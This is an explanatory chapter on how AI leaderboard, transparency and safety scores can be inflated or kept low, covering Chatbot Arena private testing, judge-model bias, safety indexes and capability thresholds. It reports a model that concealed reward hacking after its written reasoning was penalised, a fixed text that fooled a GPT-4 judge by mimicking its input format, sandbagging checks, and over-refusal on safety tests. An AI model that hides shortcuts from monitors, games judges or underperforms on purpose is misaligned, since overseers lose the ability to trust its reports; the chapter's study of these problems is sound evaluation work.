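Outsiders rarely know how many variants a developer tested. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore ask how many hidden variants a developer could have tested before luck might explain a model's lead. That number depends on how similar the variants are. In their illustrations, testing 27 related variants calls for as much caution as testing 5 to 19 independent ones. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which uses fixed questions, 391 of the 394 leads they checked between neighbouring models lacked statistical support even assuming no hidden testing. Different voters judge Arena variants on different prompts, so the random errors in their scores are probably more independent than on a fixed test.

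### Private testing before Llama 4

*The Leaderboard Illusion* brought private testing on Chatbot Arena to wide attention in April 2025. Its researchers, from Cohere, Stanford, Princeton and other institutions, combined records of about 2 million battles covering 243 models from 42 developers. The paper discloses that Cohere had entered several of its own language models on the leaderboard it was criticising.

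Arena removed private models from the data it published. To find them, the researchers ran a script that collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who they were. Arena discards votes in which a model reveals its identity, so these questions should not have affected the ratings. The researchers found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. They found 10 from Google on the main leaderboard and none from academic laboratories. According to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, and it ranked second.

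The count is approximate because models sometimes misidentify themselves. It also covers only three months, when Meta happened to be preparing a major release. But parallel testing seems to have begun earlier. In November 2024, a Google model took first place, an OpenAI model replaced it six days later, and another Google model regained the lead the next day. Google is unlikely to have developed a new model in a week, so it had probably been testing several at once.

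The researchers also entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point difference is unremarkable, but a developer who can discard the lower score still benefits from the noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Chance alone would not often produce a gap that large.

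The paper's simulations are weaker evidence. The simulated gain is about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. These results depend heavily on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. The researchers could not calculate Meta's actual gain because they had no access to the private scores of its 27 variants.

### Learning from the votes

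Developers also learn from every battle what Arena's visitors ask. A developer that serves its model through its own API receives every prompt sent to that model, while one whose model runs on another company's servers may have to request a 20% sample from Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. Some of their models appeared in as many as 34% of the battles sampled on a single day, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for the small company Reka. Private variants also bring in more data. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

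The prompts are predictable enough for this to matter. Cohere received 7.3% of its December 2024 prompts again, word for word, in January. Visitors also ask about some subjects more than others. In one released set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned Star Trek and none mentioned Chaucer.

To see how much a developer could gain from such data, the researchers trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. Each copy received the same amount of training, but the share of examples from Arena varied. The researchers compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, and also tested each copy on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam described in section 4.

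| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge, did not improve. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the responses in place of human voters. If human voters had voted the same way, the copy trained on the most Arena data would have gained about 200 rating points. ArenaHard scores had tracked Arena ratings closely across existing models, but that relationship might not hold for a model trained on Arena data.

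The training may also have been useful beyond the test. Arena's prompts come from real people, so a model that answers them better may be more helpful in ordinary conversation, which a multiple-choice exam would hardly measure. The experiment also didn't show that any company had trained on Arena data in this way, though the researchers thought it likely.

### The operators' reply and later rules

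LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of the criticism. LMArena estimated that choosing the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes would add only about 11 points. The table above gives 14 for identical variants, and the formula in *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives about 18 because it uses an approximation that is too high for numbers this small. On luck alone, LMArena's estimate was therefore closer to the truth than the paper's largest estimate. LMArena also argued that any gain from luck would disappear as new votes came in. If a rating is 13 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 would cut the error to about 6 points, even if the old votes still counted.

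LMArena added that any larger gain must come from a better model and that helping developers find their best model is good. This reply is fair if the leaderboard is supposed to measure voters' preferences, but less convincing if readers use the ranking to judge reasoning or accuracy. New votes will remove the advantage of a variant that scored well by luck, but not the advantage of one whose style voters like.

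The two sides also disagreed about whether Arena had favoured large companies. LMArena replied that every developer could submit as many variants as its system could handle, and that it had tested nine unreleased Cohere models in 2025. Its policy on unreleased models, published in March 2024, allowed developers to test them anonymously (quoted in Willison, 2024). But LMArena promised to say explicitly in future that everyone could test multiple variants, which suggests that smaller developers might not have known they could.

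One dispute over *The Leaderboard Illusion* was mostly about what counts as an open model. LMArena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of the leaderboard's activity, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. The 8.8% covers only models with the most permissive licences. The paper gives another 29.7% for models that anyone can download but that have more restrictive licences, which brings its total to nearly 39%.

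Arena has since changed many of its rules, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In July 2025 it strengthened its existing filter for repeated prompts, which then removed about 10% of all votes. It also gave more weight to battles involving rarely seen models. Since September 2025, a model that Arena tested anonymously before release has carried a "preliminary" label until it collects enough new votes.

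Under the rules Arena published in April 2026, all developers may test multiple variants, subject to system capacity. Arena keeps a public list of retired models. A developer that launches a model on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ.

These rules fall short of the paper's two main proposals, which were to publish the score of every variant tested and to strictly limit how many are tested, for example to three at a time. Arena still sends private results only to the developer, who can withdraw a variant before testing ends. It also shares conversations from these tests to help developers improve their models. Private testing is common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 tests of unreleased models alongside about 400 public ones.

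### Length, formatting and tone

Voters may prefer an answer because it is correct, but they may also like its length, headings or friendly tone. Even a slight preference for these features helps a developer. If a warmer tone raises a model's chance of beating an equal opponent from 50% to 55%, its rating rises by about 35 points. That is nearly three times the average gain from picking the highest-rated of 27 identical variants after 3,000 votes each.

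Votes respond to things other than the quality of the answer. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from battles that start partway through an ordinary chat. It found that people in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if the same company had made the model used earlier in the chat. Arena now corrects for both effects. It also adjusts many ratings for length and formatting (see section 8), but in August 2025 it stopped adjusting for style on its web search leaderboard because style affected those votes differently.

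Meta's Llama 4 Maverick became the best-known case of a developer tuning a model for voters. When Meta released the model in April 2025, it advertised a high Arena rating that belonged to a different version, labelled "experimental". In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena described that version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the downloadable version to the Arena. Its early analysis suggested that style and tone were important reasons for the high rating.

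The experimental version had ranked second, but TechCrunch reported that the downloadable version entered the leaderboard in 32nd place. Luck in choosing a variant could not plausibly explain such a large drop. The votes for the experimental version may have been genuine, but they were for a model the public hadn't received. This problem is simpler than deciding whether a friendly tone counts as quality, and requiring the tested and released models to match can largely solve it.

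Where the models do match, it is harder to tell how much of a style advantage is inflation. Clear headings can make a long answer easier to use, and many people enjoy a friendly assistant, so in section 2's terms this preparation has some value $h$. But a confident, well-organised answer may win votes from people who cannot tell that it is wrong. Arena votes record only which answer people preferred, so separating these cases requires an independent check of accuracy or usefulness.

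### When a model is the judge

Many benchmarks replace human voters with a judge model, a language model that compares two answers or grades a single answer against instructions. Using a judge model is cheaper and faster than recruiting people, but developers can also learn what it rewards.

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case, a "null model" that returned the same text whatever the question. The text disrupted the judge's comparison by imitating the format in which the judge received its instructions and the two answers. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that used a version of GPT-4 as its judge, the null model achieved a win rate of 86.5%, even after an adjustment for length. The researchers designed the text without using the benchmark's questions, so keeping those questions secret would not have stopped them. That version of GPT-4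 is now obsolete as a judge, and a person reading the answers would have noticed the trick. An ordinary developer is more likely to benefit from a subtler bias, such as a judge's preference for long answers.

Newer judge models still disagree with people. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) compared verdicts from judges including Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 with human votes from Chatbot Arena. Taken at face value, the judges' verdicts could rank models differently from the human votes.

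A judge can make many mistakes without changing the ranking, as long as its error rates are the same for every model. Suppose a judge recognises 80% of a model's true wins but also counts 30% of its losses as wins. A model that people prefer half the time would get a win rate of 55%, and one that they prefer 60% of the time would get 60%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 5, but the better model stays ahead. If the judge also favours long answers, and the first model is wordy enough that 45% of its losses are counted as wins, its win rate rises to 62.5% and it overtakes the better model. A developer who discovers this preference can raise a model's win rate by making its answers longer.

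Arena has begun to rely on more than votes. In June 2026 it launched Agent Arena, which ranks models on tasks they carry out, based partly on what happens during the work, such as whether users download the resulting files. One of its measures, called steerability, originally counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. Models that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to earn credit, and a model that made none couldn't earn any. In September 2026 Arena changed the measure to count every turn it could assess. The next month, it began using a judge model to decide whether a failed computer command was the agent's fault.

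## Safety tests and transparency indexes

Developers also get marks for safety and openness. A good mark can bring praise, reassure a regulator or meet a condition for releasing a model. On tests of dangerous abilities, a high score may instead lead to restrictions (see section 7). Some of these marks come from checklists of what a company has published, and others from tests of how its models behave.

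### One point per disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores companies on how much they disclose about their main AI models. A foundation model is a large model that can serve many purposes, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. In the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) scored ten companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 32 covered what goes into a model, such as data, labor and computing power, 33 covered the model itself, including its risks, and 35 covered its distribution and use.

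Each indicator has a public definition and public notes on what would satisfy it, so a company can see what it has to publish to earn the next point.

| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers searched public material | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies submitted reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers searched for the other six | 41 | 95 |

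The average score rose by 21 points in seven months. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the rise to companies publishing new information, on an average of 16.6 indicators each. If each of those indicators earned a point, the average without them would have been about 41, not far above the first edition's 37.

Most of these points probably depended on the index, since companies published the information in reports they wrote for it. Whether the points were score inflation depends on whether the disclosures were worth having. The new information fell mainly into three areas:

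- Several companies stated that they had not used human labor to create training data. Such a statement takes one sentence and reveals little to competitors.
- Several published the amount of computation used in training for the first time. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, gave a figure of 6 × 10²³ operations and also estimated its energy use and carbon emissions. These numbers take little effort to publish, but outsiders can use them, and they tell competitors something about how the company works.
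- Several explained how they enforce their rules for users. The value of this depends on how specific the explanation is, which a yes-or-no score can't register beyond the minimum.

So the gains included easy disclosures, substantial ones, and some that were both. In the terms of section 2, a company's effort to earn a point here nearly always has some value $h$, even when the disclosure is easy, because publishing information is part of what the index is meant to measure.

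Bommasani and colleagues (2024) concluded in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the index, together with other interventions, drives improvements in transparency. That is plausible, and some companies set up internal procedures to prepare their reports. But the researchers had also started asking companies for information directly, and some companies might have answered just as fully in 2023 if asked. The rise in scores therefore can't show how much the first round of scores changed companies' behavior.

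### When the indicators changed

The first edition announced that later editions would adjust the indicators, and the 2025 edition changed them substantially. Many of the new indicators concern training data. A company now has to name its five main sources for each way it acquires data, and other indicators cover topics such as payment for licensed data and the instructions given to data workers.

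The average fell back to 41, much as the school district's results in section 1 dropped when a new test arrived. Part of the reason may be similar, in that companies had written disclosures to fit the old questions. But the new questions may also have been harder, and the group of companies had changed. xAI and Midjourney, which came last with 14 points each, were not in either earlier edition. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 46, still 12 points below the year before.

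Scores also fell at companies that appeared in both years. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Mistral and Anthropic had submitted reports in 2024 but didn't in 2025, so the researchers had to look for the two companies' information themselves. This may account for some of Mistral's fall, but not for Meta's or OpenAI's, since both companies submitted reports again.

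Some companies had plainly become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, no longer disclosed its training computation, energy use or emissions in 2025. The indicators on computing power were largely unchanged, so harder questions don't explain the difference. Comparing the same companies only on unchanged indicators would be the best way to separate a real decline in openness from the effect of the new questions.

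Wan and colleagues found considerably higher scores among companies that prepared their own reports and worked more closely with the researchers. A score therefore partly measures how much effort a company put into the index. Wan and colleagues also suggest that the largest companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle, while IBM, which sells mainly to businesses, scored 95.

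For at least some pairs of companies, the choice of weights matters less here than on many benchmarks. Reweighting can reverse a ranking only if each company has points that the other lacks. Anthropic satisfied every indicator that OpenAI did except two, on rewards for reporting AI faults and rules for keeping and deleting data, so it would stay ahead under almost any weights that didn't heavily favor those two.

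No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on. This indicator bears directly on the scores discussed in section 4. Developers publish many evaluation results but leave out information readers need to judge whether those results are inflated.

### Grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade companies. The experts use their judgment, so they can mark down an empty policy that would satisfy a checklist. But a change in grade is harder to interpret, because the experts may have changed their standards.

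Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, information sharing and safety frameworks, which are companies' published plans for handling dangerous abilities in their models. The table compares the results with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). Scores follow the US system, in which an A is 4.0, a C+ is 2.3 and an F is 0.

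| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |

A difference of 0.03 points lowered OpenAI's grade because its score crossed the boundary at 2.3. A company just below a boundary has a strong reason to make a small improvement that the experts will notice, while one in the middle of a band can let its practices slip a little without lowering its grade. Ranks can be just as sensitive to small differences. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, but in December only 0.19 points had separated fourth place from eighth.

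Nearly constant totals can also hide larger changes. Anthropic's overall score fell by 0.01, but its grades rose in four of the six areas and fell in the other two, with risk assessment dropping from B to C+. The area for current harms had gained two indicators in the meantime, which may explain some of the improvement there.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, according to the institute, the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments. If they were rewriting their policies to please the graders, the policies should have become stronger, at least on paper. Praise is probably too small a reward to prevent the weakening. A promise to delay a dangerous model could cost a company far more than a better grade would bring, so it may accept the lower grade. The scores of the three leaders fell by no more than 0.07 points, so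 a reader who looked only at the totals would have missed most of the retreat.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

Tests of model behavior are harder to game with carefully worded policies. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, notes an expansion in safety benchmarks. But a developer may be able to raise its score on some of them by building a more capable model, without doing any safety work.

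Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested this by comparing dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning. Many of the safety scores correlated highly with general capability and with the amount of computation used in training. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting such gains in capability as progress on safety.

A simple equation separates the two:

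$$\text{safety score} = a + b \times \text{capability} + e$$

Here $a$ and $b$ describe the usual relationship across models, and $e$ is the part of a model's safety score that its capability doesn't predict. As an invented example, suppose $b$ is 0.8 and a new model scores 10 points higher on capability and 9 points higher on safety than the last one. The capability gain would predict 8 of the 9 safety points, leaving about 1 that could be credited to the developer's safety research. If the correlation between the two scores were 0.8, capability would account for 64% of the variation in safety scores, since that share is the square of the correlation.

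Ren and colleagues propose that safety research should aim at goals that are empirically separable from general progress. This is a sensible way to decide what to fund, but a safety score isn't false just because it correlates strongly with general capability. A model that knows more medicine may give less dangerous advice, which makes its users safer whatever the reason. The developer misleads people when it presents that improvement as the result of safety work.

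Correlation also can't establish the cause. The companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training. If so, subtracting the predicted 8 points would remove credit for some real safety work. And a correlation across small and large models may be much weaker among the few leading ones, which buyers and regulators usually need to compare.

### Tests that reward refusal

Many safety tests send a model harmful requests and count how often it refuses. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score, so a developer can raise the score by making the model more cautious. The model would then also refuse innocent questions that sound dangerous, such as a novelist's question about poisons.

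*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a study of how training shapes Google's models, measures both kinds of error: unsafe responses to harmful prompts, and refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful. The second measure makes it possible to tell a more cautious model from one with better judgment. Suppose a model assigns each request a degree of apparent danger and refuses anything above some threshold. Lowering the threshold increases both kinds of refusal. Better judgment moves the harmful and harmless requests further apart. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, measures that distance as

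$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of harmful requests refused, $F$ is the share of harmless ones refused, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. The following figures are invented.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 5% | 2.9 |
| More cautious | 97% | 15% | 2.9 |
| Better judgment | 95% | 3% | 3.5 |

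A test with only harmful requests would rank the cautious model first, although that model is no better than the original at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Caution can still be the right choice. If a million requests include 1,000 harmful ones and 20,000 harmless ones that look harmful, the cautious model refuses 70 more harmful requests than the original and 2,000 more harmless ones. That may be worthwhile for requests about making a biological weapon, but it probably isn't for questions about household chemicals. Readers can judge this for themselves if the evaluator reports both refusal rates, but not if the evaluator reports only a single refusal score.

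Adding harmless prompts doesn't end the gaming, since a developer can train on familiar ones too. Hidden prompts can reduce this problem (see section 10).

### Rubrics that both train and score

A rubric is a weighted list of criteria, like the one in section 1. It can give points for a warning, a safer alternative or a correct explanation, as well as for a refusal. Developers also use rubrics in training, where a judge model marks each answer and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the evaluator then uses the same criteria to score the finished model, the developer has trained directly on the scoring rule.

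A hypothetical rubric for questions about medicines gives 3 points for mentioning side effects and 2 for advising the user to see a doctor, with a weight of −5 for stating an unsafe dose. An answer that does none of these things scores 5/10 under the formula in section 1, because it earns 5 points for avoiding the fault. Adding two stock sentences, one about side effects and one about seeing a doctor, raises the score to 10/10. Training can teach a model to add these sentences to every answer, even where they distract from something more urgent.

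Testing on new questions wouldn't reveal this if the same criteria recur, because the stock sentences would earn points there too. The evaluator needs a measure that wasn't used in training, such as the judgments of overall quality in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment (see section 1). A second rubric by different experts would be a weaker check, since it might reward the same stock sentences.

### A penalty on written reasoning

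Google accidentally produced the clearest measurement of what can happen when training penalizes a visible sign of bad behavior. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for evidence of misconduct such as reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it takes a shortcut that earns a high mark without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work.

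Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports the results of a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for such shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning by mistake. Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking-related wording in the reasoning (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |
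| Signs of hacking in the solutions (start = 100) | 100 | 126 |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |

The model would have appeared to improve by 61% if scored on its reasoning alone, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose 26% over the same period.

If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs of them in the solutions, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. The number the model mentioned in its reasoning fell from about 89 to about 80, while the number a reader of the reasoning would have missed rose from about 11 to about 46. Wording about shortcuts fell much more steeply than the number mentioned, perhaps because the model described them more briefly or in more innocent terms. These figures are approximate because the measures behind them count different things.

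The model could avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. Leaving out a few words was easier and kept the reward from the shortcuts, so the ease of preparation ($k$ in section 2) was high. The evidence is unusually good because Google could check the solutions as well as the reasoning, which gave it a second measure of the same behavior.

Google also had a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the process that assigned the penalty, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but it is not evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise in signs of hacking. Models may find more shortcuts as training continues, and the penalty might even have discouraged some of them.

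The penalty was an accident, and the model adapted to it during training without anyone at Google trying to make the model look safer than it was. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the episode as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Because the episode was unintentional, it is not evidence of how often developers game safety scores, but it does show that a company could get a misleading score without meaning to. An index that gave credit for clean-looking reasoning would encourage companies to apply such a penalty on purpose.

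Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) had warned of this risk a year earlier in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They argued that developers' ability to monitor written reasoning may be fragile, and urged developers to consider how their training decisions would affect it. The size of the effect could differ considerably between models. Cheng notes that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, so the same penalty might produce less concealment in a model with weaker control.

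## Capability limits, where a high score is costly

On most benchmarks, a developer wants the highest score it can get. The incentive reverses when crossing a published threshold brings legal duties, expensive security or a halt to training. A developer near such a threshold can keep the score down without making the model less capable. It can put little effort into elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. It can also choose narrow tests, or improve the model in ways that the measure does not capture.

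Reaching a capability threshold can slow a developer's work and raise its costs. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its own safety policy. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company required its strictest security for all work on Astra, and many training and evaluation jobs stayed paused until staff had moved them to secured systems. OpenAI also began monitoring Astra whenever the model used tools, which it estimates adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work covered. The company paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for high-scoring outputs, for two weeks on its latest models, and put its largest planned run on hold. A security incident involving the company Hugging Face also contributed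 to those delays.

OpenAI announced all this while the evidence was still preliminary, even though waiting would have saved it money. Fear of an accident, or of being caught hiding one, can outweigh the incentive to score low.

### Limits on training compute

Some laws set thresholds based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, though it can contest the presumption. California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, sets a higher threshold of 10²⁶ and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Developers whose models exceed it must publish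 a report on each new model before release. A US executive order also used 10²⁶ until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

By a common approximation, a model's main training run takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable value inside the model) for each token (a word or a piece of one) it reads. A model with 100 billion parameters that reads 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European threshold. Reading two trillion more tokens would put it over that threshold.

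Compute is attractive to lawmakers because a developer knows it before training starts and can measure it without testing the model. But it measures only what goes into a model, and ability also depends on other things. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) pointed out that developers were turning to models that reason at length before answering, which uses compute that a training total leaves out. Caputo also thought that pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, might be reaching its limits. Progress in pretraining has since sped up, but the laws still don't count the compute a model uses after training.

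Better training methods open another gap, because they produce a stronger model from the same compute. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far less, and that these included some that advanced the state of the art. If that count covers every stage of training, most of the year's Claude models fall below California's threshold.

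If developers were holding back training runs to stay under a line, models would cluster just below it. Economists look for the same pattern, called bunching, in incomes just below a tax threshold. There appears to be no published evidence of bunching among AI models. Testing for it would be hard, since few models a year come near either line and many developers don't publish their compute. Outside estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two or more, which would blur any cluster. McCandlish's disclosure doesn't suggest bunching either. A company trying to avoid California's line would probably stop at around 9 × 10²⁵ rather than far below the line, so efficient training is the simpler explanation.

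### Weak elicitation

Developers' own safety policies mostly set thresholds by what a model can do, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack. The developer usually runs the tests and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. A low score from careless testing hurts only the developer on an ordinary benchmark, but under these policies it can spare the developer months of delay.

Suppose a policy sets its line at 20% success on a set of hacking tasks, and a model has a 5% chance of completing each task in one attempt. If the tester allows ten independent attempts and counts any success, the model completes

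$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

of the tasks. The model is well below the line on one test and well above it on the other. An attacker can usually try more than once, so 40% is the better guide to the danger, but a policy that doesn't fix the number of attempts lets the company report 5%.

According to Web Directions' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*, a summary of an interview, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown criticizes companies' policies because they often don't specify how much computing power a model should get in tests of dangerous abilities. Brown gives GPT-5.5 as an example of what a test with a small compute budget can miss. The model was able to disprove a well-known conjecture in geometry when it had enough compute and supporting software.

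Outside testers can also fail to elicit a model's full abilities. The 2024 critique *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* argued that the UK's AI Safety Institute seemed to have had only shallow access to Anthropic's new model. This was partly a guess, based on the assumption that Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access if it had given any. If the access was shallow, users with more time and later techniques might find dangerous abilities that the institute had missed. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside groups turn its safety filters down or off.

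METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, used two checks to try to rule out misleadingly low results when it tested GPT-5, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). An AI system read GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results might mislead. These checks depend on OpenAI answering honestly and on the written reasoning reflecting what the model is doing. Google's accidental penalty (see section 6) showed how training can make written reasoning a less accurate record of what a model is doing.

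Weak elicitation is harder to prove than a false answer because every result the company reports may be correct. The proof would have to come from a test that nobody ran.

### Just under a factor of two

Wording can also keep a company below a capability threshold. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for how much AI speeds up progress in AI. In an August 2026 risk report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2".

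*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic was less definite in a private version, where its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a true figure above 2 was plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

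METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR also made its own estimate, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes. After eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR staff concluded that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. They relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score described in section 4. Scores for Anthropic's models were rising 1.9 times as fast as before,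 but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Another is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. If overall progress has doubled, AI would account for a factor of about 1.8, and Anthropic's sentence might be literally correct. But the uncertainty is much larger than the gap between 1.8 or 1.97 and 2. A company that reports such an estimate as "not yet" 2 gives readers more confidence than the evidence supports. The threshold gave Anthropic a reason to prefer that wording, though there is no evidence that this is why it chose it.

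On November 10, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. The policy applies if the speed-up is observed or expected, and Anthropic based its decision on expected progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Outsiders can't easily check how close the decision was. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

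### Perplexity as a limit

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about a limit that would need no test of dangerous abilities at all. It would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining and before any later training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. An evaluator gives the model a passage and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities is the pretraining loss, and perplexity is its exponential:

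$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability the model gives the right token at step $i$. If a model gives the right tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, its loss is about 0.77 and its perplexity about 2.15. This means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower loss, so a limit on loss is a minimum that developers agree not to go below.

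On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and proposed that developers compare models by loss. Pachocki regards training as a search for better compression of text and believes most new abilities follow from that compression. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be".

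Progress had also become much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. The curve's shape may be partly an artifact, since OpenAI acknowledges that it tested on a small amount of text.

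Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. For example, they might first need a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. The essay concedes four weaknesses, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*:

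- Loss is difficult to compare between companies.
- A loss value doesn't correspond to any particular ability that someone could test and act on.
- Loss doesn't register advances made outside pretraining.
- Nobody knows how low loss can go.

Unlike a compute limit, a perplexity limit accounts for better pretraining methods, which lower perplexity even if the amount of compute stays the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who considers perplexity a better basis than compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

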